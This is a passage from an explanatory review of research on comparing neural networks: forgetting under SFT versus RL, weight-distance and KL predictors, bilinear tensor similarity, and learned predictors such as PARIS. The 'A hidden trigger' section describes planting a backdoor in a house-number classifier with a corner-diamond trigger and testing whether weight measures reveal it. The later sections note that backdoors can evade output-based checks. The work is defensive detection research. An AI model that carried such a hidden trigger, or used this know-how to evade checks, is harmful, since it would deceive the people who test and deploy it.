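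Yet five predictions of forgetting based on this local model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one Su and Zhang had checked. They had more success with upper bounds on the probability that the model forgets a given fact. A simplified bound, which assumes that a nudge's effects stay the same throughout fine-tuning, failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. A stricter bound held in all 112, but it covers only facts for which the estimated impact of changes in a nudge's effects is smaller than the fact's distance from being forgotten. A trial run identifies these facts in advance.

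### Weight changes lost to rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL updates only a small part of a language model while SFT changes most of it. This difference could have explained why RL causes less forgetting, but in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments the unchanged weights were an artefact of the bfloat16 number format.

This format stores a number in 16 bits, with a precision of two to three decimal digits. Near 0.1, neighbouring values are about 0.0005 apart. If an update adds 0.0001 to a weight of 0.1, the result rounds back to the old value, and even a thousand such updates in a row leave the weight unchanged. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are about 0.000008 apart, so the same update changes the weight. Small updates therefore leave many of the larger weights exactly unchanged.

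When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, nearly all the weights changed and the models performed identically. A count of changed weights can therefore reflect the number format more than the model's behaviour. Rounding can also distort a weight distance, because it removes many small changes that would otherwise add up. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the updates had full rank under every training method, so they were not confined to a few directions.

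### What the training method changes

The oracle labels provide some evidence that staying close to the original outputs prevents forgetting. SFT with these labels preserved more accuracy on the clothes than RL did at the same accuracy on digits. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL itself. The answers used for training therefore mattered more than whether the method was SFT or RL. But because oracle labels are close to what the network already predicts, they also require smaller weight updates, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of KL.

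Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward finds the solution with the lowest KL(fine-tuned‖original) of all those that are always correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another, and 0.4 to wrong ones. The lowest-KL solution removes the wrong answers and rescales the other two to 0.83 and 0.17, which gives a KL of 0.51. SFT on examples that always use the rarer correct answer would give a KL of 2.30.

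The theorem concerns reverse KL, but the best predictor in the experiment was forward KL. Forward KL would be infinite for both of these solutions, because they give wrong answers a probability of zero. The theorem therefore helps explain why RL stays close to the original model, but not why forward KL predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how a change in outputs on the new task damages performance on the old tasks.

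### Language models

They ran larger experiments on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights. They used SFT or RL to train dozens of copies on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. RL left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially as performance on the new task improved.

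In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, lower than in the digit network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates and note that the errors of the fitted curve average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this is not evidence of noise. They also give no R² for weight or activation measures in the language models, so the ranking of predictors in the table is based only on the digit network.

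They compared representations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. The score therefore distinguishes RL from SFT, but this doesn't show that it could rank SFT models by how much they forgot.

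KL has the same limitation in a concurrent study. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For the two smallest models, they report forward KL and the average number of percentage points lost on other tasks. SFT used answers from a much larger model, and Self-SFT used correct answers from the original model itself:

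| Model and new task | Self-SFT: KL | Points lost | SFT: KL | Points lost | RL: KL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
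| Qwen, arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The Pearson correlation between KL and points lost is 0.52 across the 18 models, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation. Spearman's rho is similar, at 0.54. Combining the tasks probably weakens these correlations somewhat, because the scale of KL differs so much between tasks. RL on arithmetic gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 with no points lost, while Self-SFT on knowledge gave the Qwen model a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points.

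Comparisons within a row avoid this problem. In all six rows, RL had the lowest KL and forgot the least. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from 100 examples, so some of the close cases could be noise. Still, these figures give little reason to use KL to choose between two SFT models.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found even weaker support. They fine-tuned language models on either synthetic news articles or biomedical documents. For two models, they correlated KL on the training data with the decline in instruction-following and mathematical ability. The four correlations for news were between 0.22 and 0.54. Three of the four for biomedical documents were negative, the lowest at −0.55.

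Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that each correlation comes from only six points. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.54, and from about −0.94 to 0.47 for one of −0.55. The positive correlations are compatible with a strong relation or with none. The most negative ones are hard to reconcile with a relation as strong as the one in the digit network. However, fine-tuning on biomedical documents generally caused less forgetting, which left less variation to predict.

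Penalising KL during fine-tuning didn't reliably prevent forgetting either. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning on news lowered the instruction-following score from 80.7 to 65.8 and the mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5. With the penalty, they fell to 69.8 and 27.6. A stronger penalty might have prevented more forgetting, but the model would probably have learned less from the news.

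Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared each model with its earlier version, from before its developers trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. Across seven benchmarks, the skills that had improved most in that training tended to suffer most from fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 in the four models. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the model's score just before fine-tuning, which inflates the correlations, but the gains in the most affected skills were often over 20 points, too large for this to be the main cause. KL gives one number for the whole model, so it can't show which skills are at risk.

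### Fast suppression and slow drift

A model can stop doing something long before it loses the ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this with an artificial language. Each sequence starts as one symbol and grows to 16 over four rounds. In each round, every symbol is replaced by one of six interchangeable pairs of symbols. After training a small transformer on this language, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol.

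The transformer soon almost stopped generating the deleted pairs. To see whether it still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced a pair in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the final activations for the two inputs. The activations stayed nearly identical, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more updates. (This comparison is between two inputs to one network, unlike CKA between two networks.)

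They explain the two timescales by how weight changes add up. With the optimiser Adam, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. After t steps, updates in a consistent direction move it by about ηt, but random ones partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. Moving a weight by 100η therefore takes about 100 consistent updates or 10,000 random ones. If consistent updates suppress the deleted pairs and random ones slowly damage the representation, tripling the learning rate should make suppression 3 times as fast and the damage 9 times as fast.

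The results matched this prediction at three learning rates. Late in training, the distance from the original weights grew as √t, as in the random walk that Kishino and colleagues observed in Pythia. Pythia's outputs changed little while its weights drifted, but here the drift eventually destroyed an ability that the new training data no longer exercised.

Luo and colleagues then changed the training loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of answers that were already very unlikely. The representation decayed just as before, so continuing to suppress those answers was not the cause. The result also suggests that KL can fail to predict forgetting. They did not measure KL, but on the new task it would probably level off under the changed loss while the representation kept getting worse.

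Outputs can still reveal the later damage if the test uses the right inputs. Luo and colleagues gave the transformer contexts written with deleted pairs and measured how well it predicted continuations that were still allowed. Its predictions stayed good long after it had stopped generating the deleted pairs, and got worse at about the time the representation changed. Counting deleted pairs in generated text would make the loss seem to happen earlier than it did, and testing only on the new data would never detect it.

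Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a transformer with 34 million weights, trained on documents that mixed English and French sentences and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped generating French well before 100 updates, but its activations continued to distinguish coherent French sentences from shuffled ones until after about 100. When they resumed training on both languages, the model recovered French immediately if its activations had not yet begun to lose this distinction, but much more slowly if they had. In larger models that write code, they saw a similar separation between outputs and activations only in some cases.

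### Whether a smaller weight change means less forgetting

Explanations of forgetting often refer to the size of the weight change. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAFT* that training a model on answers unlike its own forces "abrupt parameter shifts" that overwrite earlier knowledge. Their method recovered part of the lost performance by rewriting the training answers in the model's own style and adding a KL term that keeps its outputs close to the original's. Both steps act on outputs, so the improvement does not show that smaller weight changes were responsible. Li and colleagues also criticise constraints on weights for ignoring how the model behaves.

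Experiments by Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a smaller weight distance indicates less forgetting. They limited the distance by pulling the weights towards their original values during fine-tuning, and a strong enough pull preserved the representation throughout. Strong ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so away from their original values, made the representation degrade sooner. With the same network and data, greater weight distance therefore went with greater damage to the representation.

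But the pull did not slow the suppression of the deleted pairs. Even the networks that stayed closest to their original weights almost stopped generating these pairs, because doing so required only a small weight change. A small weight distance therefore indicated that a network still represented the deleted pairs, but not that it still generated them.

The inference is weaker still for models trained in different ways. In the digit network, L1 weight distance accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the better weight measures accounted for 58%. Even if one fine-tuning method moves the weights less than another, only a test on old tasks can show whether the model has forgotten less.

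## An architecture in which weights give output similarity exactly

For networks whose output is a polynomial in their input, there is a practical formula for computing the average difference between two networks' outputs from their weights. No such formula exists for the networks discussed so far. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the formula to define tensor similarity, a weight measure that needs no data and is designed to be unaffected by weight symmetries.

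### The bilinear layer

A bilinear layer has no activation function such as ReLU. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, L and R, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙), and then applies a third matrix, D:

f(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

Each hidden unit is the product of two weighted sums, so every output is a quadratic polynomial. Adding a constant 1 to the input allows linear and constant terms as well. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analysed such layers by combining their weights into a single tensor, which here is a table with three indices:

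A_kij = Σ_h D_kh · L_hi · R_hj

The entry A_kij is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ in output k, and the sum runs over the hidden units h.

A layer with one hidden unit computes x₁x₂ when L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1. Swapping L and R gives a second layer that computes the same function. Listing the weights in the order L, R, D gives the vectors (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √3, so the cosine of the flattened weights is 1/3.

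The tensors of these two layers look even less alike. The first has a single 1 in row 1, column 2, and the second has a single 1 in row 2, column 1, so their cosine is 0. But x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, so only the sum of those two entries affects the output. Symmetrising a tensor replaces both entries with their average, so both tensors then have ½ in both places and their cosine is 1.

The other symmetries don't change the tensor, because reordering the hidden units only reorders the terms of the sum over h, and doubling a row of L while halving the matching column of D leaves every product the same. Each quadratic polynomial has exactly one symmetric table of coefficients, so the cosine of two symmetrised tensors is 1 only if the two layers compute the same function, up to a positive factor.

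### From coefficients to outputs

A slightly different inner product makes the cosine a measure of outputs. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two layers with a single output each and no linear or constant terms, with symmetrised tensors A and B, the average product of the outputs is

E[f(x)·g(x)] = 2·Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + tr(A)·tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula follows from a rule for Gaussian variables: the average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ is the number of ways to split the four indices into two matching pairs. Two of the three possible splits pair an index of A with an index of B, which gives the first term. The third pairs the indices within each tensor, which gives the second. With several outputs, the products add up.

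Tensor similarity divides this average by its value for each layer with itself:

similarity = E[f·g] / √(E[f²] · E[g²])

This is the cosine between the two layers' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, and computing it requires no sampling. For the two versions of x₁x₂, the formula gives 2 × ½ + 0 = 1 for all three inner products in the cosine, so the similarity is 1. The trace term matters for other functions, such as x₁² and x₂², whose similarity is 1/3 even though the plain cosine of their symmetrised tensors is 0.

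The outputs here are the raw scores a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. If one classifier's scores are all twice another's, their tensor similarity is 1 and they predict the same labels, but with different confidence. Adding the same quantity to every label's score in one classifier would lower the similarity without changing any probability.

### Deeper networks

Stacking bilinear layers doubles the degree of the polynomial each time. Three layers with 100 inputs give a polynomial of degree 8, whose full tensor would have 10¹⁶ entries for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building it by working through the layers in order. For networks A and B, they keep a small table G of inner products between A's units and B's units, and update it at each layer:

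G_new = D_A [(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)] D_Bᵀ

G starts as the identity matrix, and the trace of the final table is the inner product of the two networks. The second term inside the brackets accounts for swaps of L and R.

This calculation takes little compute, but it loses some exactness. It leaves out the trace term, and it symmetrises each layer separately because symmetrising the full tensor would take too much computation. Two-layer networks can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring x₁x₂ or by multiplying x₁² and x₂², and the calculation gives a similarity of 0 between these two versions even though their functions are identical. A score of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low score does not prove that their functions differ. The accompanying blog post, also titled *When Are Two Networks the Same?*,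 calls the efficient calculation "a very tight approximation". That may be true of networks with a shared history, but it is not true of every pair.

### A hidden trigger

The most informative experiment used a classifier with one bilinear layer, trained on SVHN house numbers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it further after adding a small black diamond to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". This training created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The classifier answered "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing.

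They then compared copies saved before and after the backdoor training. For each measure, the shift is the average similarity between copies from the same side of the change minus the average similarity between copies from opposite sides:

| Measure | What it requires | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of flattened weights | Weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | Weights | 0.24 |
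| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | Weights and the attacked digit | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | The trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs gave both the smallest and the largest shift, depending on the images. An output measure can reveal a backdoor very clearly, but only on inputs that activate it, and an attacker chooses the trigger so that ordinary test images won't activate it.

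A small example shows how a weight measure avoids this problem. Let t be the brightness of a corner pixel that is 0 in every clean image. Then f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁x₂ + t² agree on all clean images. Over Gaussian inputs, however, E[f·g] = 1, E[f²] = 1 and E[g²] = 4, so their tensor similarity is 0.5. The measure reflects the difference because the coefficient of t² is part of the weights, whether or not any test image activates it.

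The cosine of the flattened weights also shifted more than the clean outputs did. The copies came from one training run, which is when plain weight comparison works best. The shifts are not on a common scale, though, so 0.24 against 0.15 is modest evidence that tensor similarity is the more sensitive of the two. Obtaining the 0.43 also requires already suspecting the digit 9. The blog post suggests that tracing the change to particular outputs could identify the digit, and notes that the output for 4 also changed.

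Detecting the shift required a copy of the model from before the attack, which someone who downloads only the finished model doesn't have. Even with that copy, a fall in similarity doesn't show whether the change was harmful.

Further training alone could cause a shift, but a related experiment suggests that its effect is small. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. After adding 9, they trained further on the same ten digits as a control, then removed 9 from the training data, and finally restored it. Tensor similarity for the output "9" grouped the control with the other stages that included 9, and the stage where 9 was removed with the stages before it was added. CKA on the outputs and the cosine of the weights showed this pattern much more weakly.

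### The language-model test

For language, the researchers trained a transformer with two attention layers and 2.9 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function, which is not a polynomial, so they replaced it with the product of two simpler attention patterns. They saved 101 copies of the model during training and compared every pair.

Tensor similarity divided training into distinct periods with sharp transitions. The cosine of the weights and the similarity of outputs on Pile text separated only the earliest copies of the model from the rest. The model's ability to predict common token sequences kept changing through most of training, which suggests there were later changes to find. But according to the blog post, nobody investigated what the periods correspond to, so the test doesn't establish that tensor similarity tracked anything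 useful.

The researchers also ran the copies on random Gaussian inputs and compared the outputs. In theory, tensor similarity should equal the similarity between these outputs, but the sampled version did not show the later periods either. The layer-by-layer approximation may explain the discrepancy.

Sampling is another possible reason. Each attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5, so two layers can reach degree 25. In the extreme case of f(x) = x²⁵, the average of f² comes mostly from values of x near 7 or −7. A Gaussian variable goes beyond ±7 about once in 400 billion draws, so a realistic sample would miss the values that dominate the exact result. A polynomial that spreads its degree over many inputs would be less extreme, but in a deep network the formula may still mostly describe behaviour on inputs that never occur.

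### Gaussian inputs and real ones

A reader of the blog post similarly objected that much of the measured difference between language models would come from behaviour on random strings, which matters little to most users. One of the researchers replied that they consider this an advantage, and that the inner product could include the covariance of a chosen dataset. This is a reasonable reply for finding backdoors, because a trigger may well be a strange string. But the objection is stronger when the goal is to predict how often two models disagree in normal use, because Gaussian inputs with the dataset's covariance are still nothing like sentences.

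Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested other kinds of input on the very small task of finding the second-largest of four numbers. They trained five one-layer networks on each of nine input distributions, saved 14 copies of each network, and correlated tensor similarity with the similarity of outputs on the actual inputs. The Pearson correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. The networks learned never to choose that number. As a result, many of their weights had little effect on the answer but still contributed to the tensor.

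These correlations probably overstate how well the measure would rank similar networks, because the copies ranged from barely trained to fully trained. Most of the networks were also poor at the task. A bilinear layer without constant terms gives the same output for x and −x, which limited accuracy to about 50% on the six distributions that are symmetric around zero.

### The cost of the architecture

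Tensor similarity is useful in practice only if people are willing to train networks of this kind. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million weights each. The version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss as a standard transformer. Nearly all of the extra data was needed because of the bilinear attention, which also added about 10% more weights.

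At a smaller size, the polynomial versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that this was because other people had tuned the training settings for standard attention at that size, and estimates the true difference at between 15% worse and 10% better. The larger models also normalised their query and key vectors, which is not a polynomial operation, so the exact theory does not fully cover them. A gap of a few percent would be acceptable for many research models, but leading language models have far more than 500 million weights, and nobody has shown that the gap stays small at that scale.

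### Approximating ordinary networks

Existing networks could in principle gain some of these benefits through approximation. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the polynomial that best matches a layer on Gaussian inputs. For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, their method gives

ReLU(x) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x²

This accounts for about 97% of the variance in the unit's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. For a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, so one could compare two such networks by their approximations. The remaining few percent could contain a backdoor. The fit is also poor far from typical inputs. At x = −10, the formula above gives about 15, while the true output is 0. The method covers only one hidden layer, and the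 number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree.

### Learning a comparison from examples

A paper from November 2026 takes a different route. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, train a neural network to predict representational similarity scores from the weights of other networks. They call the method PARIS. It works as follows:

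1. Train a large collection of networks. Theirs had 2,000 ResNets and 1,350 vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.
2. Run the networks on the same 1,000 images and compute similarity scores between their layers.
3. For each layer, draw a graph of all the computation before it, with a node for each unit and the weights on the edges.
4. Train a graph neural network to predict the scores from pairs of these graphs.
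5. Apply it to new networks, using only their weights.

Reordering hidden units only relabels the graph's nodes, so it does not change the prediction. For attention, the graph stores the product of the query and key matrices, as in the alignment method of Theus and colleagues. PARIS does not guarantee the same result after units are rescaled, although its accuracy changed little in a test.

One version, PARIS-Ind, turns each layer's graph into a list of 128 numbers and compares the lists. The other, PARIS-Joint, processes both graphs together. In a test on 50 ResNets, these were the correlations with the true scores, alongside those for a plain cosine between the networks' filters:

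| Score to predict | Filter cosine | PARIS-Ind | PARIS-Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear CKA | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GULP | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Disagreement between linear probes | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The weights of ordinary networks therefore contain much more information about representational similarity than cosine similarity captures. Depth alone does not explain the result, since predictors given only a layer's relative depth did worse, and PARIS kept its advantage when the compared layers were at matching depths.

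Lin and colleagues also compared PARIS with tensor similarity. Because tensor similarity cannot handle ReLU or softmax, they used 300 three-layer linear networks. Tensor similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with linear CKA and 0.52 with probe disagreement, while PARIS-Joint had correlations of 0.97 and 0.67. The test favours PARIS because it learned to predict these scores, while tensor similarity measures something else.

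Predicting the scores saves time only when there are many comparisons. For 200 layers, PARIS-Ind took 177 seconds to prepare, compared with 74 seconds for running the networks and preparing the scores directly. Each comparison then took 1.1 milliseconds instead of 40.5, so PARIS-Ind becomes faster overall after about 2,600 comparisons. This break-even point excludes the 5.6 GPU hours needed to train the predictor and the 658 needed to train the collection of networks. PARIS-Joint was slower than direct measurement at both stages.

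The predictions were also useful for stitching, although PARIS had not been trained on any stitching results. PARIS chose five of 20 possible ways to join two networks, and trying only those five gave results close to those from trying all 20.

None of the five targets compares the outputs of the original networks. Probe disagreement comes closest, because a linear probe on the last hidden layer works much like the network's own final layer. Even a perfect prediction of CKA would correlate only modestly with output differences, as CKA itself does. Lin and colleagues could better test whether weights can predict behaviour in ordinary networks by training the same method directly on output disagreement. The predictor would still depend on the images used to compute its targets. A backdoor that no reference image triggers would leave those targets almost unchanged, so the predictor would not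 learn to respond to it.
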